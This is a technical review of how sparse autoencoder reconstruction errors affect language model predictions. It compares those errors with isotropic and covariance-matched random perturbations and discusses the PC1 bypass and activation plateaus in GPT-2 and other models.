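The model needs PC1, which is one possible defense of the high score. Replacing the component along PC1 with its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 nats to 8.44 and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. But most of the variation along PC1 can be easy to reproduce. When Delisle and Tan used the average for each token position instead, GPT-2's loss came back to within 0.004 nats of the original, and Llama-3.1-8B's matched its original loss to three decimals. In these two models, most of the variance explained comes from reproducing a number that the token's position almost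 determines. Position averages were not enough for Qwen, whose loss was still 4.44 nats.

Published SAEs differ in how much this affects them. The median ratio of U₂ to U was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and between 1.02 and 1.05 for three older collections, including OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For the OpenAI SAEs, Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before encoding it, which largely removes the outliers. Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of 1.03 for one of these SAEs on the rescaled activations and 10.9 after converting back to the original units. A figure for variance explained is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which units were used.

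### Taking the dominant component out of the SAE

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called the bypass. They subtract the mean from each activation, remove the component along PC1, and train the SAE on what is left. When they splice the reconstruction into the model, they add back the original component and the mean. This preserves the signal required for the attention sinks, and the SAE only has to reconstruct the rest of the activation. The bypass requires one additional number per token.

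They tested it at the middle block of nine models, using SAEs with 64 active directions:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance missed overall | Variance missed outside PC1 | Splice cost (nats) | Splice cost with bypass (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
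| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The total variance an SAE misses is a poor guide to how much the standard splice raises loss. Qwen's SAE misses the least variance, yet it raises loss 44% more than Gemma-2-9B's, which misses the most and raises loss the least. Leaving out PC1 doesn't solve the problem, since Pythia-70M's SAE misses the least of the remaining variance but raises loss the second most. Comparisons between models are rough, but this is what one would expect if directions other than PC1 also differ widely in their effect on the output.

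The bypass helps because standard TopK SAEs waste active directions on massive activations. TopK does not limit the size of the entries it keeps, so a dictionary can reproduce PC1 with one direction that points along it, or with several whose components outside PC1 cancel. For example, equal amounts of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) add up to a vector along the first axis. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active directions were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to describe the rest of the activation. If the components outside PC1 do not fully cancel, they also leave an error there, which is magnified by the size of these activations.

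Tokens with massive activations made up only 1.9% of Qwen's tokens. The bypass cut their mean squared error outside PC1 from about 21,000 to 2,500, which accounted for two thirds of the overall improvement. Even on ordinary tokens, a standard SAE for Qwen used 27 of its 64 active directions on PC1-aligned entries, while GPT-2's used about three, so GPT-2 had much less to gain from the bypass.

The splicing results in the table come from one SAE per model, and the smaller reductions may not be reliable. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan averaged over three SAEs per model on a smaller set of text, and found the large reduction in Qwen again but not the 8% reduction in GPT-2. The bypass lowered Qwen's spliced loss from 2.505 nats to 2.462, and to 2.465 when the SAE used one fewer active direction to compensate for the additional number. GPT-2's spliced loss was 4.114 nats with or without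 the bypass, and 4.116 with the bypass and one fewer direction.

A simpler remedy is to drop tokens with massive activations from the SAE's training data, but this raises the loss if the SAE's reconstructions still replace the activations at those tokens. GPT-2's spliced loss rose to 5.32 nats because the SAE had to reconstruct activations unlike any it had trained on.

The same experiment included whitening, which rescales the activations before SAE training to make the variances of the principal components more equal, and undoes the rescaling afterwards. In Qwen, whitening increased the total squared error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, and so lowered the variance explained, yet the spliced loss fell from 2.505 nats to 2.465, about as much as with the bypass. In GPT-2, whitening slightly reduced the error outside PC1, from 13.7% of the variance to 13.4%, but the spliced loss rose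 from 4.114 nats to 4.136. Whitening changes which errors the SAE avoids, but the rescaling does not depend on F, so it can also move error into directions that affect the loss more.

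## Reconstruction errors compared with random perturbations of the same size

The KL divergence after a splice measures how much an SAE's errors change the model's predictions, but not whether that change is unusually large for errors of their size. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size. On average, the random errors changed the predictions much less, which suggested that SAE training leaves errors in directions that affect the model more than random ones do.

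### The equal-distance test

Gurnee used GPT-2 small and SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on its residual stream. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation. The text consisted of 2 million tokens in 16,000 sequences of 128.

For each activation x, Gurnee drew a random point at the same distance ε from x as the reconstruction. One way to do this is to draw 768 numbers independently from a normal distribution, rescale the resulting vector to length ε and add it to x. Every direction is then equally likely, so the perturbation is isotropic. He replaced the activations one layer at a time, first with the reconstructions and separately with the random points, and measured the KL divergence for each.

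The approximation KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ shows what this comparison measures. For a small error at a single position, averaging over all directions of length ε gives ½ε²T/n, where n is the number of coordinates and T is the sum of F's diagonal entries. The SAE's divergence divided by this average is

ratio = (δᵀFδ / ε²) / (T / n).

The numerator is the output's sensitivity in the direction of the SAE's error, and the denominator is the average sensitivity over all directions. The error's length cancels. In the earlier example with two numbers, the sensitivities were 3.6 and 0.09, so the average is 1.845. The ratio is 1.95 for an error in the first number and 0.05 for an error in the second.

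### Controls for length and angle

A reconstruction can differ from the original vector in both angle and length, so Gurnee controlled for these as well as for the distance between the two vectors. He measured the angle by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Replacement for x | Property it has in common with the reconstruction | Explanation it tests | KL compared with the reconstruction's |
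|---|---|---|---|
| Random point at distance ε | Distance from x | Any error of this length would do as much damage | Much lower |
| Random vector with x's length | Cosine similarity to x | The change in angle is responsible | Much lower |
| Random vector with the reconstruction's length | Cosine similarity to x, and length | The changes in angle and length are jointly responsible | Much lower |
| x, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | Length | The reconstruction is simply too short | Almost zero |
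| Reconstruction, rescaled to x's length | Direction | Restoring the length repairs the damage | Slightly higher |

The strictest of these controls is the random vector that matches the reconstruction in both length and angle to x. The lengths of two vectors and the angle between them determine the distance between them, so this vector also matches the reconstruction's distance from x. Only the direction of its component perpendicular to x is random. Suppose x has length 10 and its reconstruction has length 9, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The squared distance from x is then 100 + 81 − 2 × 10 × 9 × 0.9 = 19 for both the reconstruction and the matched random vector.

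The three random controls gave about the same KL divergence. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost always nearly perpendicular to x. In the example, a random point at the same distance would have a length of about √(100 + 19) = 10.9 and a cosine similarity to x of about 0.92, close to the reconstruction's 0.9, so matching the distance nearly matches the angle too. Gurnee used the equal-distance control for most of his other tests.

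### How large the gap was

At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstructions caused an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did. They also raised cross-entropy two to four times as much, which means they made the predictions worse, not just different.

Gurnee plotted the divergence for all the tokens at each layer and found that the whole distribution had shifted toward higher values, so the gap between averages does not come only from a few tokens with very high divergence.

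If KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, a random error would have to be 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the SAE's to cause the same divergence. Splicing in an SAE that misses 10% of the variance would then be about as harmful as adding random noise equal to 22% to 45% of the variance. This conversion is rough for errors as long as an SAE's.

The gap was smaller for attention layers. Gurnee repeated the basic test with another group's SAEs, which reconstruct the concatenated outputs of all the attention heads in a GPT-2 layer. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, so at the low end the reconstruction did slightly less damage than a random perturbation of the same size. The change in vector length also explained more of the gap than it did in the residual stream, though this depended on the layer.

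Gurnee had expected a weaker effect here because an attention splice changes the output of only one layer, not the whole residual stream. This explains why the attention splices had a smaller absolute effect, but not why the ratio was closer to one, since the random points also changed the output of only one layer.

### Replacing a single position

When a splice covers the whole text, errors at different positions can reinforce one another. For instance, an SAE with no direction for "this text is in French" might make the same error at every position. An attention head that averages over 100 positions would pass on this shared error in full, while independent random errors of the same size would largely cancel, leaving an average about a tenth as long as a single error. The SAE's errors could therefore do more damage than random noise even if the error at each position, taken alone, were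 no more harmful than a typical random one.

Gurnee tested this by replacing the activation only at position 32 of each sequence and measuring the KL divergence there and at later positions, averaged over 16,000 sequences. All the replacements caused less divergence than when they covered the whole text, but the reconstruction still caused more than the random point. At positions 32 and 33, it caused more than twice as much at every layer, except at position 33 for layer 11, the last block, where only one attention layer is left to carry the change forward.

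Correlated errors are therefore not necessary for the gap. They may still widen it when the splice covers every position.

### Five hundred random errors for one token

Averages don't show how a particular reconstruction compares with other possible errors of the same size. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random points that were as far from the layer 6 activation as the reconstruction was. He then calculated how many standard deviations the reconstruction's KL divergence was from the mean KL divergence of those points.

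Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random perturbation of the same size, and many others did far more. This is compatible with the shift in the whole distribution, because the histograms pooled all tokens and did not compare each reconstruction with alternatives for the same token. The gap between reconstruction and random damage also depended on the token and its position, and tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers.

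### Why shrinkage does not explain the gap

The two rescaling controls are strong evidence that shrinkage does not explain the difference in effect between reconstruction errors and random perturbations. Shrinkage was an obvious candidate in 2024 because the L1 penalty in Bloom's SAEs makes their reconstructions shorter than the original activations. However, shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the predictions. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most of the effect of a uniform change in length.

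Lengthening the reconstruction made the result slightly worse, perhaps because it moved the reconstruction further from x. For a fixed angle, squared error is smallest when the reconstruction's length equals x's length times the cosine similarity. In the example, that is 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is already the reconstruction's length. Stretching it to 10 raises the squared distance from 19 to 20.

Uneven shrinkage is harder to exclude. If an activation contains 5 units of one direction and 2 of another, and the SAE returns 4.8 and 1, no single scale factor can correct both. When a commenter raised this possibility, Gurnee replied that his control tested only for uniform shrinkage.

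Newer SAEs are less prone to the problem, but their reconstructions can still have smaller norms than the original activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a shortfall of about 10% in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. When a reconstruction's direction is slightly off, making it somewhat shorter than the original activation minimizes squared error, so the shortfall is not by itself a sign of a defect.

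### Explanations for the gap

Gurnee did not know what caused the gap. The first hypothesis he lists is that the random baseline was a bad one. He gives the example of an activation space with 1,000 dimensions, of which the activations use only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. A random error would put half its squared length into the ignored dimensions. The activations hardly vary in those dimensions, so an SAE can reconstruct them accurately there, and nearly all of its error would fall in the 500 dimensions that affect the model. The SAE error would therefore do about twice as much damage as a random error of the same size.

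By the same calculation, GPT-2's lowest ratio, 2.2, would arise if the SAE's errors stayed within 349 of the 768 dimensions, and its highest, 4.5, if they stayed within 171, provided the model was equally sensitive to all of those dimensions and ignored the others. One commenter thought this explained the gap. If so, the gap reflects GPT-2's activations much more than the quality of the SAEs.

Other hypotheses attribute the problem to the SAEs. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing many things at once, even when the activation contains them. For example, GPT-2's position embeddings span about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing the position alone accurately could require 20 active directions. Similarly, a mention of Central Park may also activate directions for New York City, New York State and the United States. An SAE may drop some of these entirely, which might harm the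 model's predictions more than slight noise in all of them would. Gurnee also suggested that some of what the model represents may be nonlinear, and so hard to reconstruct as a sum of fixed directions.

The gap could also come from how the SAEs were trained. They may not have trained for long enough, which could be tested by checking whether the gap changes with more training. They also had the same dictionary size and roughly the same L0 at every layer, although some layers probably have more to represent, and the gap varied a lot between layers. Both sets of SAEs were trained on GPT-2, and Gurnee guessed that other models would behave differently.

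A commenter on *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* suggested an explanation in which the gap is weak evidence that SAEs work. Suppose later layers take the dot product of the activation with many directions and treat small values as zero to filter out interference. A random error of length ε typically has a component of ε/√768 along any given direction, which is less than 4% of its length. If ε is 1 and changes below 0.1 are filtered out, almost none of the random error gets through. An SAE's error may instead lie along a few of the directions the later layers use, where a change of 0.5 or 1 can alter what they compute.

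This argument depends on the threshold. If later layers read equally from all directions and responded in proportion to the square of each change, spreading an error over more directions would not change its effect, because its squared components would add up to the same total.

If the commenter's account is right, slightly changing the SAE's active entries while keeping the same directions active should do more damage than a random error of the same length. Gurnee found the account reasonable but thought it too simple for the data. If it were the full explanation, he argued, random errors should all have similar effects, and the reconstruction should always be far out in the tail of their distribution. In his test with 500 random points, many reconstructions were near the middle of the distribution.

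### Attempts to replicate the result

Logan Riggs reported a partial replication in the comments on *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. He used SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs of the first two blocks of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and matched the random perturbations by cosine similarity instead of distance.

At the attention output of GPT-2's first block, Riggs's result differed from Gurnee's. One of his random perturbations caused a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats, while the SAE caused 0.46. Riggs thought both his result and Gurnee's were probably correct. His perturbation had a low cosine similarity, meaning a large error, and further tests showed that this layer was unusually fragile, with damage rising steeply at low similarities. He suggested that SAEs might do less damage than random perturbations when errors are large and more when they are small, which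 is the case researchers care about more.

The two attention experiments are not directly comparable, because Gurnee's SAEs reconstructed the attention heads' outputs before the layer combines them. Riggs's result still shows that the ratio can depend on the size of the error, and an equal-distance test measures the ratio only at the error size a particular SAE produces.

The fullest rerun is Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They again used GPT-2 small, about 2 million tokens and Bloom's SAEs, and added SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained. For both sets of SAEs, isotropic random errors again did much less damage than reconstruction errors of the same size, so the gap was not specific to Bloom's training. Most of the gap disappeared when the random errors had directions typical of real activations, although this varied by layer.

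No one seems to have published a rerun of the equal-distance test on a larger model, or with TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, in 2025 or 2026. The ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 is therefore a result about GPT-2 small and SAEs from 2024. Gurnee asked others to try the test on their own models, and his guess that GPT-2 might be unusual remains open.

Engels and colleagues come closest to extending the result. They used linear regression to predict each SAE's error vector from the original activation, which would fail if the errors were independent isotropic noise. For Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They could also predict the error's squared length in both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. So the errors of newer SAEs on larger models are far from random too. But predictable errors are not necessarily more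 harmful than random errors of equal length, because they can still lie in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

### Whether the errors contain missing information

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and suggested more tentatively that they may be missing important parts of what the model has learned. His data support the first claim for the SAEs he tested, since their errors have a different effect from isotropic noise of the same length. The second claim needs other evidence, because even an SAE with a perfect dictionary could fail the equal-distance test.

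Suppose a dictionary contains exactly the directions the model uses, but the encoder sets one entry to 2.8 when it should be 3. The error has length 0.2 and lies entirely along a direction the model uses. A random error of that length would typically change the same direction by only 0.007, with the rest spread over directions that the model may ignore or filter out. The reconstruction would therefore do more damage than the random point, even though the dictionary is complete. An SAE that lacked the direction would produce an error of the same length along the same line on a token where the correct value was 0.2, so the test would give both SAEs a bad score.

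An experiment by Lee and Heimersheim makes the innocent reading more plausible. They pushed GPT-2's layer 6 activations along dictionary directions that were not active in the text. For every SAE they tried, these pushes changed the output more than isotropic pushes of equal length. An error made up of dictionary directions should therefore do more damage than isotropic noise, whether or not the dictionary is complete. Gurnee's commenter had proposed a slightly different test, which was to change the entries already active.

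Experiments on what the errors contain give better evidence that the reconstructions are missing information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studies how Gemma-2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers treated the reconstruction errors as separate terms in their account of the computation, then replaced some of them with those from a matching prompt that called for the other verb form. This made the model favor that form more, so the errors seem to have carried information about the prompt.

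A commenter suggested a less interesting explanation, that removing error terms hurts the model because later layers may then receive unfamiliar inputs and malfunction. One of the researchers found this plausible but said it does not readily explain why error terms from another prompt favor that prompt's verb. The commenter agreed that the verb result made the explanation much weaker, though both effects could be present.

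*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found a similar problem with crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained jointly on the activations of two models, here a base model and its chat version. The paper tested how well different approximations of the chat model's activations reproduced its predictions. Over full responses, using the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the KL divergence slightly more than using its reconstruction, so the part the dictionary left out was at least as informative about the chat model's behavior as the part it captured.

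But missing directions may account for only some of the damage. Engels and colleagues split the error into the part they could predict linearly from the activation and the remainder. They suspect that the predictable part contains more directions the SAE has not yet learned. When they trained a new SAE on each part, 59% of the variance was left unexplained for the remainder and 54% for the predictable part. In a layer of Gemma 2 9B, adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. If their interpretation is right, a good share of the loss comes from something other than unlearned directions, but the difference of five percentage points between the new SAEs supports that interpretation only modestly.

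Some evidence also suggests that reconstructions preserve most of the information that matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step toward either a different real activation or that activation's reconstruction, and recorded where the model's output changed most sharply. The results were almost identical for the two targets, with a small shift that the paper attributes to some loss of information. This is a fairly coarse test, because the distance between two activations is large compared with a typical reconstruction error.

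### The gap as a target for better SAEs

Gurnee recommended that researchers report the KL divergence for both the reconstruction and a random point at the same distance, and he saw closing the gap between them as a promising goal for new training methods. Reporting both numbers is useful, but the ratio of the first to the second would be a poor target on its own, because an SAE can lower it by making longer errors, without preserving the model's predictions any better. Suppose a reconstruction causes a divergence of 0.12 nats and a random point at the same distance causes 0.04, a ratio of 3. Another SAE also causes 0.12 nats, but its errors are twice as long. If divergence grows with squared length, a random point at the new distance causes 0.16 nats, and the ratio falls to 0.75.

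A larger error can still come with better predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares two kinds of sparse replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The alternative keeps a subset of the layer's own neurons and passes their output through a trained linear map. This alternative left substantially more variance unexplained than the transcoders did, but its KL divergence was lower. Adding terms to its output removed some of the extra error but did not lower the divergence.

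## Do the errors look unusual against realistic perturbations?

Gurnee first guessed that the gap arose because isotropic noise is a bad baseline, with most of it falling in directions where real activations barely vary. A fairer baseline is a covariance-matched perturbation, a random error that varies across directions in the same proportions as real activations do.

### Weighting sensitivity by variance

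For small errors, KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ. The average of δᵀFδ over many random errors is tr(F E[δδᵀ]), where E[δδᵀ] is the average of δδᵀ and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two kinds of small noise with the same E[δδᵀ] therefore give about the same average KL.

For isotropic noise of length ε in n dimensions, the expected divergence is ½ε² × tr(F)/n, as before. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, covariance-matched noise with the same average squared length has E[δδᵀ] = ε²Σ/tr(Σ), so its expected divergence is

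½ε² × tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ).

Suppose activations have variance λᵢ along principal component i, and the output's sensitivity along that component is fᵢ. Then tr(F)/n is the plain average of the sensitivities, and tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ) is their average weighted by variance. Covariance-matched noise does more damage than isotropic noise only if the model tends to be more sensitive along components where its activations vary more.

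For example, two of ten components might each have a variance of 45 and a sensitivity of 4, while the other eight each have a variance of 1.25 and a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Noise of length 0.2 | Squared length in the two large components | Average sensitivity | Expected KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 20% | 1.2 | 0.024 |
| Covariance-matched | 90% | 3.65 | 0.073 |

If a reconstruction with the same error length increased the loss by 0.07 nats, it would look three times as harmful as random noise in one comparison and ordinary in the other.

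In real models, variance and sensitivity are only loosely related. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how strongly small changes in Gemma-2-2B's activations affect the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 prompts. A few directions carried most of the effect. The researchers then deleted the third of directions with the weakest effect from the activations, without using an SAE. This left 95% of the loss recovered at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, measured against zero ablation. Their SAEs with 40 active directions recovered 98% and 97% from the full activations, so deleting the weakest third increased the loss more than splicing in an SAE did. Those directions must contain much of the activation, though some of it may be the constant average, which the deletion also removed and which is not part of the variance.

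### Random directions that resemble activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already generated covariance-matched vectors by drawing them from a multivariate normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real GPT-2 activations. They found that isotropic directions changed the output much less. But they used each random vector x′ as a destination, pushing the original activation x in the direction x′ − x.

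Lee and Heimersheim argue that comparing SAE errors with such directions is unfair because the directions subtract the original activation x. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to x′ gives (1 − t)x + tx′, so moving 30% of the way removes 30% of whatever was specific to x, as well as adding content from x′. Removing content seems especially damaging. Lee and Heimersheim cite Jack Lindsey's earlier finding that deleting an active dictionary direction affects a model far more than doubling it.

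Much of the push x′ − x consists of subtracting x's deviation from the average activation. The average is common to x and x′, so it cancels, leaving the deviation of x′ minus the deviation of x. If the two deviations are independent and equally long, subtracting the deviation of x accounts for half of the push's squared length, and the cosine similarity between the push and that deviation is −0.71.

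Lee and Heimersheim replaced these directions with two that do not involve x:

- The cov-random mixture is the difference between two vectors drawn from the covariance-matched normal distribution.
- The real mixture is the difference between two real activations sampled from the 2 million tokens of text.

They scaled each difference to the length they wanted and added it to x. If activations are sums of feature directions, as SAE researchers usually assume, a real mixture is also such a sum, but with some negative weights, which the model may never produce by itself.

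Both kinds of mixture have covariance 2Σ before scaling, so the quadratic formula predicts about the same damage from each. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they did almost equal damage, and both did more than isotropic noise. Pushes from x toward another vector did more damage than the corresponding mixtures. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that pushing toward a real activation changed the output sooner than pushing toward a random one. Most of that difference disappeared when neither direction was computed by subtracting x, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was now less confident in the result.

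The normal distribution can approximate real activations poorly when massive activations dominate the covariance. If GPT-2's first tokens count toward Σ, nearly every normal draw will point largely along the first principal component. A pair of real activations from 128-token sequences includes a first token only about 1.6% of the time, so mixtures of real activations would look quite different. The two mixtures agree closely, which suggests that this did not distort the layer 6 results much, but the possibility is a reason to run both baselines on other models.

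Differences between real activations have since become a common control. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) used them for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B because such differences favor directions of high variance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) averaged several of these differences to make what it calls its "most stringent non-feature baseline". Both papers tested directions that might represent concepts and did not test reconstruction errors, so they do not extend Gurnee's comparison to newer models.

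### The rerun on GPT-2 small

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's substitution at every token position, testing both isotropic noise and mixtures of the same length as the SAE's error. The mixtures' average KL divergence was generally much closer to the reconstruction's than the noise's was. At layer 6, SAEs of different sparsity had nearly the same divergence as the cov-random mixture, but the match varied considerably at other layers. Lee and Heimersheim could not say whether this variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or some peculiarity of the layers. They also relied on averages, and the few individual curves they looked at were less clear-cut.

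Most of the excess that Gurnee found at layer 6 therefore seems to come from the shape of GPT-2's activation space. The SAE could still be flawed even if its errors do only as much damage as covariance-matched ones, because a well-behaved SAE would not produce covariance-matched errors. Squared-error training rewards an SAE most for reconstructing the high-variance components accurately. Delisle and Tan's SAEs are an extreme case, since they reproduced the first principal component almost perfectly.

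In the ten-component example, suppose an SAE misses 5% of the variance in the two large components and 45% in the eight small ones. It then misses 4.5 units of variance in each group, which together make up 9% of the total. Random noise spread across the components in the same way would have an average sensitivity of 2.25 and cause 0.045 nats at length 0.2. That is nearly twice as much as isotropic noise causes, but only 62% as much as covariance-matched noise. If the SAE's actual errors caused 0.073 nats, they would match the covariance-matched baseline but still cause 1.6 times as much as random noise with the same spread. The spread of the errors may also differ from layer to layer, which is one possible reason for the uneven results.

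Mixtures are too mild in another way, because an SAE's errors partly subtract the original activation. When a reconstruction has the length that minimizes squared error, the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and so points partly against the activation. The cosine similarity between the error and the activation's deviation from the mean is then about minus the square root of the fraction of variance unexplained. For an SAE that misses 14% of the variance, this is −0.37, about halfway between a mixture, at 0, and a push toward another activation, at −0.71. Matching this kind of angle made little difference when Gurnee tried it with isotropic noise, but it could matter more for noise confined to the directions that activations use.

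### Extending the error directions

To compare errors at other lengths, Lee and Heimersheim rescaled each reconstruction error at layer 6 to lengths from 0 to 101 and added it to the original activation. For scale, two real activations at that layer are 81.6 apart on average.

For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, close to the curve for the cov-random mixture. The similarity at layer 6 is therefore not limited to one error size. The trace formulas predict that the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length from the start, which doesn't match these curves. The formulas can explain why one kind of noise does more damage than another, but they can't reliably estimate how much more.

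Error directions from sparser SAEs did more damage at the same length. Sparser SAEs usually make longer errors too, so their squared error understates how much damage the extra sparsity does.

End-to-end SAEs behaved differently. Lee and Heimersheim tested one kind trained only to match the model's output and another, from Braun and colleagues, that is also trained to keep activations in later layers close to their original values. For both, extending the errors barely changed the output until a length of about 50, after which the divergence rose sharply. The low initial damage is expected from their training. The later rise suggests that the error directions are harmless only up to a certain distance.

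The effect of sparsity was also less regular. Beyond a length of 70, sparser end-to-end SAEs had more damaging error directions, but Lee and Heimersheim report that the pattern reversed at short lengths. For the SAEs trained only on output divergence, the reversal vanished when they replaced KL divergence with a measure of how far the last layer's activations had moved. They suspect that training on KL divergence caused the reversal.

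Lee and Heimersheim speculate that the SAEs trained only on output divergence keep it low by exploiting regions that real activations do not normally occupy. Their evidence is indirect. The dictionary directions of these SAEs are closer to isotropic, and perturbations along less meaningful directions can usually be larger before they do harm. If they are right, an SAE could do much less damage than covariance-matched noise without describing the activations any better. A low ratio would then show that the SAE had learned where errors have little effect on the output, which is useful for preserving predictions but is little evidence of whether its dictionary is correct.

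### How two parts of the error contribute to the loss

An error that does an ordinary amount of damage overall could still contain a small part that causes most of it. Engels and colleagues provide one test by splitting the error into a linearly predictable part (the linear error) and a remainder (the nonlinear error).

They replaced the layer 20 activation in Gemma 2 9B with x̂ plus one of the two parts of the error. They scored each part by the share it removed of the loss increase caused by x̂ alone. If x̂ alone raises the loss by 0.10 nats and adding the linear error reduces that increase to 0.05, the linear error scores 50%. They tested every Gemma Scope SAE at that layer with either about 60 active directions per token or a dictionary of about 16,000 directions.

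Engels and colleagues compared the scores with each part's size, measured both by its length and by the share of the missing variance it restored. By either measure, the reductions were mostly proportional to size, though the linear error may have contributed slightly more than its share.

The quadratic formula helps to interpret this. If a and b are the two parts, then

(a + b)ᵀF(a + b) = aᵀFa + bᵀFb + 2aᵀFb.

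The residual of a linear regression is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the last term averages to zero if F is the same for every token. The damage from the two parts then adds up to the total, and contributions proportional to squared length mean that the model is about equally sensitive to both. This is only approximate because F varies between tokens. But the experiment gives no evidence that the nonlinear error, which Engels and colleagues suspect comes largely from the SAE's own mistakes, is especially harmful.

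That leaves open whether either part does more damage than random noise of the same length, and which part carries the information that later layers need. In the comments on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, the reader who had raised the possibility of unfamiliar inputs proposed splitting the errors in the grammar experiment the same way. If only the nonlinear part proved necessary, that would support the unfamiliar-input explanation. If the linear part was responsible, the reader suggested, the errors might contain intermediate results that are small but spread over several dimensions. An SAE gains little from learning these, because they use up several dictionary directions and reduce the squared error only slightly.

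### What "pathological" can still mean

Gurnee's label can refer to several different problems, and each calls for its own baseline:

| Baseline | What it has in common with the SAE's errors | What greater damage from the SAE's errors would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Length | The errors lie in directions more sensitive than average, perhaps only because activations do too |
| Covariance-matched noise or a real mixture | Length, and a concentration in directions that activations use | The errors are worse than ordinary variation between activations |
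| Noise with the covariance of the errors themselves | Length and spread over directions | Something beyond the average spread of the errors makes them harmful |
| Real errors shuffled between tokens | The error vectors themselves | Errors tend to fall on the tokens where they do the most harm |

The shuffled baseline is particularly relevant when SAE errors remove information. Suppose an SAE lacks a direction for plural subjects. The resulting error occurs only where the subject is plural, which is also where the model needs that information to choose the verb. The same error might do little harm in an unrelated sentence. Covariance-matched noise can't reveal this pattern because it doesn't account for which error belongs to which token. But shuffling can subtract a direction from an activation that never contained it, which can produce an unnatural result.

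*Where to Approximate* (2026) uses similar controls in a vision model that combines several images of a scene. It studies the errors caused by pooling some of the model's internal vectors to save computation. The paper compares these errors with isotropic noise, with the real errors shuffled between tokens of the same image, and with random errors drawn within the subspace that holds 90% of the real errors' squared length. For errors introduced after step 12, the model's linear response shrank the real errors (median gain 0.905) and amplified random errors of equal length (median gain 1.195). Approximation errors are therefore not always worse than isotropic noise.

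The claim that SAE reconstruction errors are exceptionally harmful for their size looks wrong at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and remains unsettled at its other layers. It is still plausible that SAEs lose information in systematic ways, since a systematic error and a random one can do the same average damage. A reconstruction that adds 0.1 nats of loss also still adds that much when compared with a fairer baseline. Ordinary SAE training doesn't optimize for the effect on later layers, so it would be surprising if the resulting errors did much less damage than realistic noise.

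## Why models tolerate small perturbations

Lee and Heimersheim found that an ordinary SAE's error at layer 6 of GPT-2 small had little effect when they scaled it down and a growing effect as they scaled it up. Random perturbations of a real activation can produce a more extreme version of this pattern, in which the output barely changes over a long range and then changes abruptly. Researchers call the range with little change an activation plateau. An SAE reconstruction is also a perturbed activation, so it should barely change the output if it lands on the plateau around the original.

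### A plateau in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text and changed a single activation, the last token's, at the input to the second block. They turned it toward a random vector while keeping its length fixed. In symbols, the activation x became

cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u,

where θ is the angle of the turn and u is a direction of length one perpendicular to x. The random vectors were covariance-matched, not isotropic. The KL divergence barely moved until θ reached about 40°.

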